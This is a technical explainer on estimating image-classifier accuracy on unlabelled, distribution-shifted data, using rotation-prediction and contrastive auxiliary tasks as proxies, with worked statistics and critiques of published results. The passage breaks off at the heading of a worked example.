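# Self-supervised auxiliary tasks as a proxy for classifier accuracy on shifted data

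## The problem of measuring accuracy without labels

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "horse" for a photograph. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly. Measuring accuracy normally requires labels, which are the correct answers for the test inputs, but classifiers are often used on data that nobody has labelled. Machine-learning researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs alone. One approach gives the classifier a second task whose correct answers are known without human labelling, such as identifying the angle by which a computer has rotated an image. Researchers then use its accuracy on this task as a proxy for its accuracy on the original one.

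*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models away from their training conditions, includes Camelyon17, a set of small patches from microscope images of lymph-node tissue at five hospitals. A standard network trained to detect breast cancer in these images classified 93.2% of patches correctly at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70.3% at a hospital outside the training set. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would get 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Differences in how laboratories stain their slides are the most likely cause. The new hospital could not simply subtract 23 points from the advertised accuracy to find its own, because accuracy there varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over repeated training runs of the same network.

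More recent systems have the same problem. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was trained on Duke University mammograms to recognise the edges of breast masses, then tested on mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a software vendor. Its area under the curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.95 to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD. The scores of two other models with different designs fell by about as much.

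These figures exist only because someone had labelled the new sites' images. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe the more usual case, in which a local hospital scans patients under its own protocols and has no expert to annotate the results. In other settings, the labels arrive late. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower defaults months after it approved the loan. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that engineers meanwhile watch for changes in the incoming data, although these changes correlate only weakly with the loss of performance.

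### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. There are several kinds, and they affect accuracy very differently. Here *x* denotes an input and *y* its correct label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Researchers can create this shift by corrupting images. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) uses a software package with 15 types of corruption, including blur, noise and weather effects. It also uses natural shift, which arises between independently collected sources of data, by replacing one collection of handwritten characters (MNIST) with another (EMNIST). Corruptions are easy to produce in any number and strength. Natural shifts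 are scarcer, and they can involve several changes at once, as when a new hospital has both a different scanner and different patients.

The mix of classes can change too. In label shift, the textbook case, p(*y*) changes while the appearance of each class, p(*x*|*y*), stays fixed. Spiculated (spiky) edges, which often mean invasive cancer, appeared in 17 of the 103 images in the Emory test set of Moffett and colleagues and on 280 of the 449 masses in the iCAD set. Doctors call a change in how common a disease is a prevalence shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) gives a practical reason for distinguishing it from a change of scanner: corrections that work for the scanner fail when the prevalence has changed.

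In concept shift, the meaning of the label changes, and p(*y*|*x*) changes with it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, discuss a medical example in which annotators at two sites would label the same image differently. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, tests an extreme case by permuting the class labels and leaving the test inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, while a detector that monitored the inputs stayed at its no-shift level.

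Even when a shift is visible, its cause can be ambiguous. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded activity drops, users may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave, or a faulty database join may have written zeros over the records of people who are still listening. The team tried two estimators of the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms). The first, which assumes that the population changed, was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. The second, which assumes that the recording changed, was off by 0.41 when behaviour had changed and by 0.05 when the join had failed. An estimator therefore relies on an assumption about the kind of shift, even if its user has not made one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues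 (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that without any such assumption no method works in every case.

### Automatic model evaluation

The formulation that much of the later work on images follows comes from Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, who named the problem automatic model evaluation, or AutoEval. Let *f* be a trained classifier and let *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ be the *m* inputs of a test set. With labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ the accuracy would be

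a = (number of inputs for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / m.

Without labels, the task is to find a function A that takes the classifier and the unlabelled inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1 as close to the true accuracy *a* as possible. Whoever builds A may use the labelled training data, but no labels from the new site. The test set must have the same classes as the training set.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes estimating one fixed model's accuracy on many test sets from finding which of many models is best on one test set. AutoEval originally addressed the first problem.

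Deng and Zheng estimated accuracy without labels by fitting a regression in which each data point was a whole dataset. They started from labelled MNIST digits that the classifier had not trained on, pasted each digit onto a random piece of a photograph, and applied three of six image transformations, such as a change of brightness or a small rotation, at random strengths. These changes don't alter which digit is shown, so the labels carry over. Repeating this gave them 3,000 synthetic test sets, each with a known accuracy. They described each set by a few statistics, fitted the regression from the statistics to the accuracy, and applied it to real, unlabelled sets.

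The method assumes that its synthetic alterations resemble real shifts in data, an obvious weakness that its developers acknowledge. It would still produce an accuracy estimate for a test set made up entirely of new classes, but the estimate would be wrong.

### Estimators that need no second task

The simplest statistic for the regression is a distance. Deng and Zheng pass the training images and the test images through the classifier, collect the features (the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer), and compute the Fréchet distance between the two clouds of features. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it is

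FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The bet is that accuracy falls as the distance grows. Deng, Tu and colleagues point out that the link is often inconsistent.

Other estimators use the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes. Average confidence is the mean of the highest probability for each input in the test set, so a mean of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, which makes this estimate too high, and Li and colleagues add that the bias differs between common and rare classes. A variant, difference of confidence, starts from the known accuracy at the training site and subtracts the drop in average confidence.

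Another estimate of accuracy is the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold. This estimate depends heavily on the threshold. On the USPS digit dataset, where the true accuracy was 64.1%, Deng and Zheng got estimates of 43.6% with a threshold of 0.7 and 32.9% with 0.9. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses labelled data from the training site to find the threshold at which the share of inputs above it equals the accuracy. It then applies the same threshold at the new site.

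One way to estimate accuracy without using predicted probabilities is to train two networks on the same data from different random starts and measure the share of test inputs on which they agree. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe that this estimate is too high when the networks make the same mistakes, so they train groups of models to disagree with the classifier where it is probably wrong.

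### Tasks whose answers come free

A self-supervised task is one in which a computer generates both the question and the correct answer from the data. In rotation prediction, the computer rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to identify the angle. In the jigsaw task, the computer cuts the image into tiles and shuffles them, and the network has to recover the original arrangement. In contrastive learning, the computer makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring, and the network learns to find one copy in a batch when given the other. Researchers devised such tasks to teach networks useful features without human annotation. The tasks are also attractive for estimating accuracy because the network's answers to them can be checked on any set of images without human labels, including images from an unfamiliar hospital.

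The proxy method trains one network on both the main task, which is the classification that people care about, and a self-supervised auxiliary task. The tasks share a backbone that turns an image into features, and each has its own small output layer. If images from a new site disturb the shared features, accuracy on both tasks should fall. The auxiliary accuracy, the share of auxiliary questions that the network answers correctly, can be computed at the new site, and a line fitted on synthetic test sets converts it into an estimate of main-task accuracy. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) introduced the method in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, with rotation as the auxiliary task, after finding that the two accuracies rose and fell together across synthetic test sets. This relationship is not guaranteed, because an image can be easy to orient but hard to classify.

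### Judging an estimate

Studies in this field report several statistics, and it is easy to be impressed by the wrong one. Suppose that a classifier faces five test sets and that two estimators, A and B, produce these figures (in per cent):

| Test set | True accuracy | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 84 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 86 |
| 3 | 70 | 85 | 64 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 68 |
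| 5 | 50 | 75 | 48 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely the pairs of true and estimated values follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. Estimator A scores 1, because each of its estimates is exactly 50 plus half the true accuracy. Estimator B scores 0.91.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares only the order of the numbers. A again scores 1, but B scores 0.80 because it puts set 2 above set 1 and set 4 above set 3. ρ is the natural statistic for choosing among models. For example, *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models without labels and reports a ρ of up to 0.943. With six models, ρ has that value when one pair of neighbours in the ranking is swapped.

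R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variation in true accuracy that a fitted line accounts for. For a straight line with one predictor, it equals *r*², so it is 1 for A and 0.83 for B.

The last two statistics measure the errors directly. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the estimate and the true value, which is 15 points for A and 5.6 for B. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap, so it gives large errors more weight. It is 16.6 points for A and 5.9 for B.

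So A has the higher correlation on every measure, but its estimates are nearly three times as far from the true accuracies. On set 5, A's estimate is 75% for a classifier that is right half the time. Someone who knew the linear relationship between A's estimates and the true accuracies could correct each estimate by doubling it and subtracting 100. But finding that relationship requires test sets with known accuracies, and the same relationship has to hold at the new site, which a correlation measured on synthetic sets cannot establish.

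Across Deng and Zheng's synthetic sets, accuracy fell as Fréchet distance grew, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.91. They fitted a line to predict accuracy from distance and tested it on two real collections of digits. For SVHN, which consists of house numbers in street photographs, the predicted accuracy was 26.3% and the true accuracy was 25.5%. For USPS, the figures were 50.1% and 64.1%. The RMSE over the two was 9.87 points, nearly all of it from USPS.

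A similar line for photographs gave an estimate of 79.8% on the Caltech collection, where the true accuracy was 93.4%. Caltech's photographs show objects that stand out against simple backgrounds, so they are easy to classify but very different from the training photographs. The distance was therefore large, and the line predicted a low accuracy. When Deng and Zheng replaced the line with a small neural network that also received the feature means and a condensed form of the feature covariances, the Caltech estimate rose to 89.4% and the RMSE on the digits fell to 1.46 points.

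## Rotation prediction and the line that turns it into an accuracy estimate

The Fréchet distance measures how far a new set of images lies from the training images, but not how well the network performs on them, which is why the line based on it gave such a low estimate for Caltech. In 2021 Deng and colleagues replaced the distance with the network's accuracy at rotation prediction.

### One network with two outputs

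Most of the network is an ordinary image classifier, such as a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer design). Its output layer, the classification head, converts the features computed by the earlier layers into K probabilities, one for each class. Deng and colleagues add a rotation head, which converts the same features into four probabilities, one for each possible rotation. Each head is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the features for each possible answer. A softmax function then converts the sums into positive numbers that add up to 1.

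A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so the rotation head adds only about 8,200 weights to a network that has more than 20 million. A head this small can only use information already in the features, so the backbone has to represent an object's orientation as well as its class.

Training uses one loss for each task. Let *x* be a training image with correct class *y*, and let R_r(*x*) be the same image turned by *r* degrees. Write p(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the classification head gives to the correct class, and q(*r* | R_r(*x*)) for the probability that the rotation head gives to the correct turn. The losses are

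L_cls = −log p(y | x)

L_rot = −¼ × [log q(0 | R₀(x)) + log q(90 | R₉₀(x)) + log q(180 | R₁₈₀(x)) + log q(270 | R₂₇₀(x))]

L = L_cls + L_rot.

L_cls and L_rot are both cross-entropy losses. Each is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and gives the correct rotation probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 for the four copies of the image. With natural logarithms, L_cls is 0.22, L_rot (the average over the four copies) is 0.30, and their sum L is 0.52.

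Training adjusts the weights to reduce L across the training images. Each head's weights affect only that head's loss, but the backbone's weights affect both losses, so training favours features that are useful for both tasks.

Joint training also requires a network built for the purpose. Someone with a finished classifier must either retrain it with a rotation head or attach a head to the existing backbone. Attaching a head takes less compute, but the backbone is then never trained to predict rotation. Several later tests of the method used this second approach or something close to it, which makes their results harder to compare with the original ones.

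### Scoring the rotations on new images

At a new site the computer makes all four rotated copies of each unlabelled image and passes them through the backbone and the rotation head. With *m* images there are 4*m* questions, and the auxiliary accuracy is

a_rot = (number of rotations identified correctly) / 4m.

Random guessing would score 25%. Testing each image at all four rotations, instead of one chosen at random, removes the chance variation in which rotation each image gets. It also ensures that a network biased toward answering "0 degrees" gains nothing from that bias. Every image is assumed to start upright, which makes little sense for images with no clear upright orientation.

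Sampling error is a minor problem here. With *m* independent images, the standard error of the auxiliary accuracy is at most 50/√*m* percentage points, or about 1.1 points for 2,000 images. Unlabelled images are usually plentiful, so a user can reduce this error by collecting more. However, more images do not reduce errors in converting rotation accuracy to classification accuracy.

The conversion is necessary because a network's rotation accuracy can't be read directly as its classification accuracy. On the standard test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network DenseNet-40-12 identified 91.3% of rotations and 94.8% of classes. When Deng and colleagues trained the same design on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it identified 75.2% of rotations and 74.6% of classes.

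### Why rotation

Deng and colleagues set three criteria for an auxiliary task. It should not make the main classification harder to learn, require more than very small changes to the network, or lower the classification accuracy. The last criterion matters most to a user, who would otherwise have to accept a less accurate classifier to get an estimate of its accuracy.

Rotation prediction met all three. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, in per cent, for three networks trained with and without the rotation task:

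| Network | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 92.86 ± 0.10 | 92.84 ± 0.10 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 94.65 ± 0.15 | 94.75 ± 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 92.31 ± 0.13 | 92.51 ± 0.20 |

None of the differences is larger than the variation expected between training runs. This is perhaps unsurprising, since telling which way up a horse is requires finding its legs and head, which also help identify it as a horse.

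The jigsaw task did worse than rotation on the last criterion. Its accuracy tracked classification accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.953 for a ResNet-26 and 0.958 for a ResNet-44, against 0.975 and 0.981 for rotation. But classification accuracy was only 90.90% and 91.81% with the jigsaw task, compared with 92.84% and 93.73% with rotation. For the ResNet-26, that is 9.1 errors per hundred images instead of 7.2, an increase of more than a quarter.

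Colorization, in which the network restores the colours to a grey version of an image, failed earlier, at the training stage. Deng and colleagues found that discarding the colours made training unstable when the network had to learn classification at the same time. They did not try contrastive accuracy, which later work used instead of rotation.

Deng and colleagues write on their project page that they had not tried giving the rotation head features from a layer before the last, but they expected the correlation to hold as long as the two tasks shared some features. They had not tried object detection either, which would first have required a good way to generate many labelled test sets.

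### How closely the two accuracies move together

To measure the relationship between the two accuracies, Deng and colleagues needed many different labelled test sets with the same classes. Very few real collections qualify, so the team made synthetic test sets, as Deng and Zheng had done for the distance method.

They trained LeNet-5, a small early network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then made 1,000 test sets by pasting the MNIST test digits onto backgrounds taken from photographs. For CIFAR-10 they used 500 test sets. Of these, 75 came from CIFAR-10-C, an existing benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They made each of the other 425 by applying, at random strengths, three transformations picked at random from a list of seven: sharpness, brightness, contrast, colour temperature, histogram equalization, solarization (which inverts the bright pixels)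 and rotation.

They used the same recipe for 12 classes of object from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 600 images in each class. Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, and CIFAR-100 also got 500 sets each. For every set they computed both accuracies of one fixed network, so that each test set became a single point on a graph. Pearson's *r* over these points was as follows, with *r*² calculated from it:

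| Training data | Classes | Network | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | DenseNet-40-12 | 0.977 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | DenseNet-40-12 | 0.950 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-26 | 0.918 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-44 | 0.910 | 0.83 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | VGG-19 | 0.921 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | ResNet-50 | 0.919 | 0.84 |
| COCO | 12 | ResNet-50 | 0.883 | 0.78 |

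The correlations are high across several network architectures. They may weaken as the number of classes grows, because classification gets harder while the rotation task always has four answers. Deng and colleagues speculated that *r* would fall somewhat with, say, 10,000 classes but stay high. The drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 fits that idea. But COCO has the lowest correlation in the table with only 12 classes, so something besides the number of classes must matter.

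There are reasons to read the table cautiously. The 500 test sets are not independent environments, because within each setup they all contain the same underlying images, and the alterations come from a list of only seven transformations. One of the seven is itself a rotation, which directly disturbs the auxiliary task. The network has to choose among four rotations in 90-degree steps, and an image already tilted by some other angle is an unusual input.

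Correlation also depends on how widely the accuracies vary. If the true accuracies of the test sets have a standard deviation of *s*, then the typical miss of a least-squares line is

s × √(1 − r²).

If *s* is 15 points, an illustrative value, the typical error is 3.2 points at the CIFAR-10 correlation of 0.977 and 7.0 points at the COCO correlation of 0.883. Severe corruptions lower accuracy a lot, which makes *s* large and helps produce a high *r*. The hospitals or cameras a user wants to compare may differ by only a few points, and a 7-point error would hide those differences.

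In an independent study, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested rotation prediction on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 18 types of corruption at five severities. They used three networks that had been trained on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, before learning the CIFAR classes. Averaged over the networks, R² was 0.816 on CIFAR-10, clearly below the original study's 0.95, and 0.866 on CIFAR-100, about the same as the original average of 0.86 across three networks. Both the networks and the test sets differed from those in the original study, so it isn't clear what caused the gap on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the test sets held up better than the linear fit, with Spearman correlations of 0.926 on CIFAR-10 and 0.954 on CIFAR-100.

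### Fitting the line

The line that converts one accuracy into the other has two unknown numbers, a slope w₁ and an intercept w₀:

a_cls = w₁ × a_rot + w₀.

Deng and colleagues fit it to the synthetic test sets, where both accuracies are known. Ordinary least squares would choose the line that minimises the sum of squared misses, but a few freak test sets could then tilt it. They use the Huber loss instead. If the line misses a test set by *e*, the cost is

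e²/2 when |e| ≤ δ, and δ|e| − δ²/2 when |e| > δ,

where δ is a cut-off that the user chooses. With δ at 2 points, a set that lies 2 points from the line costs 2. A set that lies 20 points away costs 38, where half its squared miss would have been 200. Unusual sets therefore have less influence on the line. This is sensible if they are accidents of the image processing. It is less helpful if the user's own data turn out to resemble them.

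The estimated classification accuracy is the rotation accuracy times the line's slope, plus its intercept. If the slope is 1.5 and the intercept is −45 percentage points (invented figures), a new site where the network identifies 90% of rotations correctly gets an estimate of 1.5 × 90 − 45 = 90%, and a site with 80% gets 75%. A slope above 1 magnifies errors, so here a rotation accuracy that is 2 points too high makes the estimate 3 points too high.

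Fitting the line takes little data because it has only two parameters. Deng and colleagues found that the error on real test sets stabilized once they used more than about 200 synthetic sets. Deng and Zheng got good results with as few as 50 for their earlier line, which was based on distance. The neural network they tried in place of that line needed many more sets, and larger ones.

The method still requires labels, although none from the new site. Every synthetic set is made by altering a seed set, a labelled set of images from the same source as the training data. The network must not have trained on the seed images, because its accuracy on them would be too high and so would the estimates from the line. Deng and colleagues used the standard test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the validation images of COCO. A developer of a medical classifier would have to hold back some expert-labelled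 scans. The alterations must also leave the correct label unchanged, which is easier to guarantee for a photograph of a bus than for a scan in which blur could hide a small lesion.

The line applies only to the network it was fitted on. A new network has different rotation and classification accuracies on the synthetic sets, so it must be run on all of them again to fit a new line. Recent work treats this as a serious problem, because organisations now choose among many models that change quickly. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested several estimators on five image classifiers that were new to them. Deng and Zheng's distance-based regression was off by 11.8 points on average. The paper's own method trains one shared estimator on a pool of reference models, then adjusts only a short list of numbers for each new model, using labelled data sets that the team already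 has. Its average error was 3.8 points, and each new model took one to two minutes. The paper did not test a rotation line, which would also need a rotation head in every model.

### Estimates for six real test sets

The real test of the line is on data that nobody made by altering the seed set. Deng and colleagues used six such collections. SVHN (house numbers) and USPS (scanned digits) tested the network trained on MNIST. CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs gathered to resemble CIFAR-10, tested the CIFAR-10 network. Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet, each cut down to the 12 shared classes, tested the COCO network. The figures are in per cent, and the last column is the estimate minus the truth:

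| Test set | Training data | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 24.84 | 23.06 | +1.78 |
| USPS | MNIST | 53.10 | 65.52 | −12.42 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91.89 | 88.15 | +3.74 |
| Caltech | COCO | 90.70 | 92.61 | −1.91 |
| Pascal | COCO | 89.29 | 86.43 | +2.86 |
| ImageNet | COCO | 90.98 | 87.83 | +3.15 |

Five of the six estimates are within 4 points of the true accuracy, but the estimate for USPS is more than 12 points too low. Deng and colleagues do not explain this error. A plausible reason is that the line was fitted on one kind of change and applied to another. The synthetic digit sets differ from MNIST only in their backgrounds, while USPS digits have plain backgrounds and differ in the writing and the scanning. Some digits also look much the same upside down, which may add to the error.

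The digit estimates are still useful despite that miss. The classifier is nearly three times as accurate on USPS as on SVHN, and someone who saw only the estimates would know that it fails on SVHN and does much better, though not well, on USPS.

CIFAR-10.1 is a more typical case, since the shift is mild and the question is how much accuracy has dropped. A network of the same design scored about 94.8% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, so the true drop was about 6.6 points. The line predicted a drop of about 2.9 points, which was better than assuming no change but missed more than half of the decline.

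The method's apparent best result, an RMSE of 2.68 points on the three photograph collections, is no better than guessing 89% accuracy for each collection. Deng and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it follows from the published figures, in which the three true accuracies average 88.96% with a standard deviation of about 2.65 points. Nobody could have known in advance that 89% was the right guess, but the comparison means that the rotation line did nothing to tell these three collections apart.

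The order of the estimates supports the same conclusion. The highest estimate is for ImageNet at 90.98%, just ahead of Caltech at 90.70%, but the classifier was actually best on Caltech by nearly 5 points. The true accuracies span 6.2 points, while the estimates span only 1.7. With three test sets, this could be bad luck, but it is also what one would expect if the line's typical error is about as large as the differences it has to detect.

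We can also judge an error of 2.68 points by how many labelled images it would take to match it. If a user labels *n* randomly chosen images from the new site and counts the classifier's mistakes, the resulting accuracy estimate has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), where *a* is the true accuracy as a fraction. For an accuracy of 89%, about 135 labelled images give a standard error of 2.68 points. Labelling 135 photographs of dogs and buses takes a few minutes. An estimate of this quality is much more useful when an expert has to read each image, or when the site keeps changing and somebody would have to repeat the labelling.

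Rotation prediction estimated accuracy better than the distance it replaced, at least for photographs. Deng and Zheng's line had an RMSE of 8.62 points on the same three collections, mostly because it underestimated accuracy on Caltech by 13.6 points. The rotation line underestimated it by only 1.9 points. A network can tell which way up the objects in Caltech's photographs are, however different they look from the training images. On the digits, the two lines did about equally badly, with RMSEs of 9.87 and 8.87 points, and both greatly underestimated accuracy on USPS. The two studies did not use identical classifiers, so small differences between these figures mean little.

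### The rival that needs a threshold

Deng and colleagues compared the line with two simple estimators. One is the share of images whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. The other uses entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. They scale it to run from 0, when one class gets everything, to 1, when all classes get the same, and count an image as correct if its entropy is below a threshold. The table gives the RMSE of each estimator in percentage points:

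| Estimator | SVHN and USPS | CIFAR-10.1 | Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.8 | 16.74 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Confidence above 0.9 | 24.85 | 1.30 | 8.25 |
| Entropy below 0.2 | 22.97 | 1.05 | 5.82 |
| Entropy below 0.3 | 17.98 | 5.65 | 0.41 |
| Rotation line | 8.87 | 3.74 | 2.68 |

On CIFAR-10.1, three of the four thresholds beat the rotation line. On the photographs, an entropy threshold of 0.3 gave an error of 0.41 points, compared with 2.68 for the rotation line, but the same threshold was the worst of the five methods on CIFAR-10.1. Choosing the right threshold for a new site would require knowing the true accuracy there, which is the quantity being estimated. Rotation was the best method only on the digits, but it was never the worst, and it didn't need to be adjusted for each test set.

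This advantage has limits. The rotation method also requires someone to choose which transformations go into the synthetic sets, and a different selection would give a different line. The comparison also covers only fixed thresholds. Deng and colleagues remarked that the simple estimators might become practical with a way to select the threshold. Average thresholded confidence provided one the following year, and Garg and colleagues reported that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

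### Beyond the shifts used to fit the line

All the estimates for real data are extrapolations. For any test set T, one can write

a_cls(T) = w₁ × a_rot(T) + w₀ + ε(T),

where ε(T) is whatever the line gets wrong on that set. A high correlation on the synthetic sets means that ε is small for blurred, noisy and recoloured copies of the seed images, but it puts no limit on ε for photographs from another camera or another country. A rotation score inside the range of the synthetic sets offers little reassurance, since two sets can share a rotation score and still differ in every other respect.

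Deng and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first edited Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet with operations they had not used to fit the line. One version of each collection had patches blanked out and fewer colour levels, and the other had black specks and smoothing. Classification accuracy fell on the edited images, and the estimates mostly fell with it. The error was 0.01 points on the first version of Caltech, 2.95 points on the second, and 6.35 points on the first version of Pascal. They also applied the COCO line to four other natural test sets with different kinds of shift, and the RMSE was 3.07 points. To improve the estimates, they suggested adding a measure of distribution distance to the regression or correcting the line with a few labelled images from the new site.

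*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) reported larger errors from a more demanding test of classifiers trained on ImageNet. Guillory and colleagues fitted their regressions on synthetic corruptions and then predicted accuracy under natural shifts, which included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Rotation was among the measures that did worse than the classifier's average confidence, which was itself off by 9.2 points on average. Rotation also did worse on types of synthetic corruption left out of the fitting, where its average error was 9.3 points, against 7.6 for average confidence.

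Unlike Deng and colleagues, however, Guillory and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and trained only the rotation head. Features learned for classification alone may hold little information about orientation, or that information may break down under different conditions from the information about class. Their result is good evidence against adding a rotation head to a finished classifier, but weaker evidence against joint training, which they did not test.

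The same uncertainty applies to the 2023 DataCV Challenge, a competition whose organisers supplied rotation prediction as a baseline. Its regression used 1,000 synthetic versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. *Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023), the winning entry, reports the baseline's RMSE on 40 other test sets as 7.13 points for a ResNet-56 and 13.39 points for a RepVGG-A0, both small image networks. Both errors are well above the 2.68 and 3.74 points that Deng and colleagues reported for photographs.

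A breakdown by type of test set appears in Ecosyste.ms' *DataCV Challenge @ CVPR 2023* (2023), a copy of the organisers' guide to the competition. The figures are RMSEs in percentage points:

| Test sets | ResNet-56 | RepVGG-A0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (1 set) | 7.3 | 16.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10.1 (19 sets) | 6.4 | 17.1 |
| Photographs from Flickr (20 sets) | 7.8 | 8.1 |

CIFAR-10.1 allows the most direct comparison because Deng and colleagues used it too. Their jointly trained DenseNet's estimate was off by 3.7 points, while the estimates from the competition's two networks were off by 7.3 and 16.7. Both competition networks were downloaded with weights already trained for classification alone. The lack of joint training may explain the larger errors, but the networks also differ in design, and neither study varied one factor at a time.

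The change from synthetic to natural images explains only part of these errors. In the RepVGG-A0 column, the errors are less than half as large on the Flickr photographs as on the corrupted images, even though the corrupted images resemble the synthetic sets more closely. For the ResNet-56, the three figures are nearly equal. Some networks seem to have a looser link between rotation prediction and classification to begin with.

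## Contrastive accuracy as the proxy

Rotation prediction fails on images that have no clear upright orientation. Deng and colleagues give balls and aeroplanes as examples, because even a person may be unable to tell how far they have been rotated. A contrastive task avoids this problem because the network only has to match two altered copies of the same image. *CAME* (Contrastive Automated Model Evaluation; Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) used contrastive accuracy instead of rotation accuracy to estimate classifier accuracy, and reported much smaller errors.

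Peng and colleagues wanted an estimator that could run on small devices without storing the training images, which distance-based methods need for comparison. Rotation-based methods don't need the training images either, so any advantage CAME has over rotation must be in the accuracy of its estimates.

### Training the network to match copies

CAME takes its task from SimCLR, a method of learning image features without labels that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two copies of each image in a batch of *N* by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. For each of the 2*N* copies, the network has to identify the other copy of the same image among the remaining 2*N* − 1.

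If the alterations are poorly chosen, a network can have high contrastive accuracy without learning much that helps it classify. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of alteration, the network matched the copies almost perfectly but learned poor features. They suspect that, with cropping alone, the network matched copies by their colour, since two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours.

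CAME's network has a shared backbone *f*, a classification head and a projection head *g*. The projection head turns an image's features into a vector, z = g(f(x)), scaled to length 1. The similarity of two copies is the dot product of their vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. SimCLR's users discard the projection head after training, but CAME's users have to keep it to compute the score.

If copies *i* and *j* come from the same image, SimCLR's loss for finding *j* from *i* is

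ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ / τ) ],

where the sum runs over every copy *k* in the batch except *i* itself. The number τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. The contrastive loss L_NCE is the average of ℓ over all 2*N* copies.

This is the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) proposed in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It is the cross-entropy loss for picking the correct match from a set of candidates. They also used it to put a lower bound on the mutual information between two signals, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. This does not affect CAME, because CAME only counts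 correct matches.

The formula that Peng and colleagues print has no temperature, although their experiments used one, normally 0.07. It also leaves the matching copy out of the sum, which gives a known variant called the decoupled contrastive loss. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) also derives this variant.

The joint loss is

L = L_cls + λ × L_NCE,

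where λ is the weight of the contrastive task. The best CIFAR-10 result came with λ = 0.001. With 128 images in a batch, a network that guesses has a contrastive loss of log 255, or about 5.5, which adds less than 0.006 to the total. Guessing among ten classes gives a classification loss of about 2.3. CAME thus trains mostly on classification, whereas Deng and colleagues gave rotation and classification equal weight.

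### A batch worked by hand

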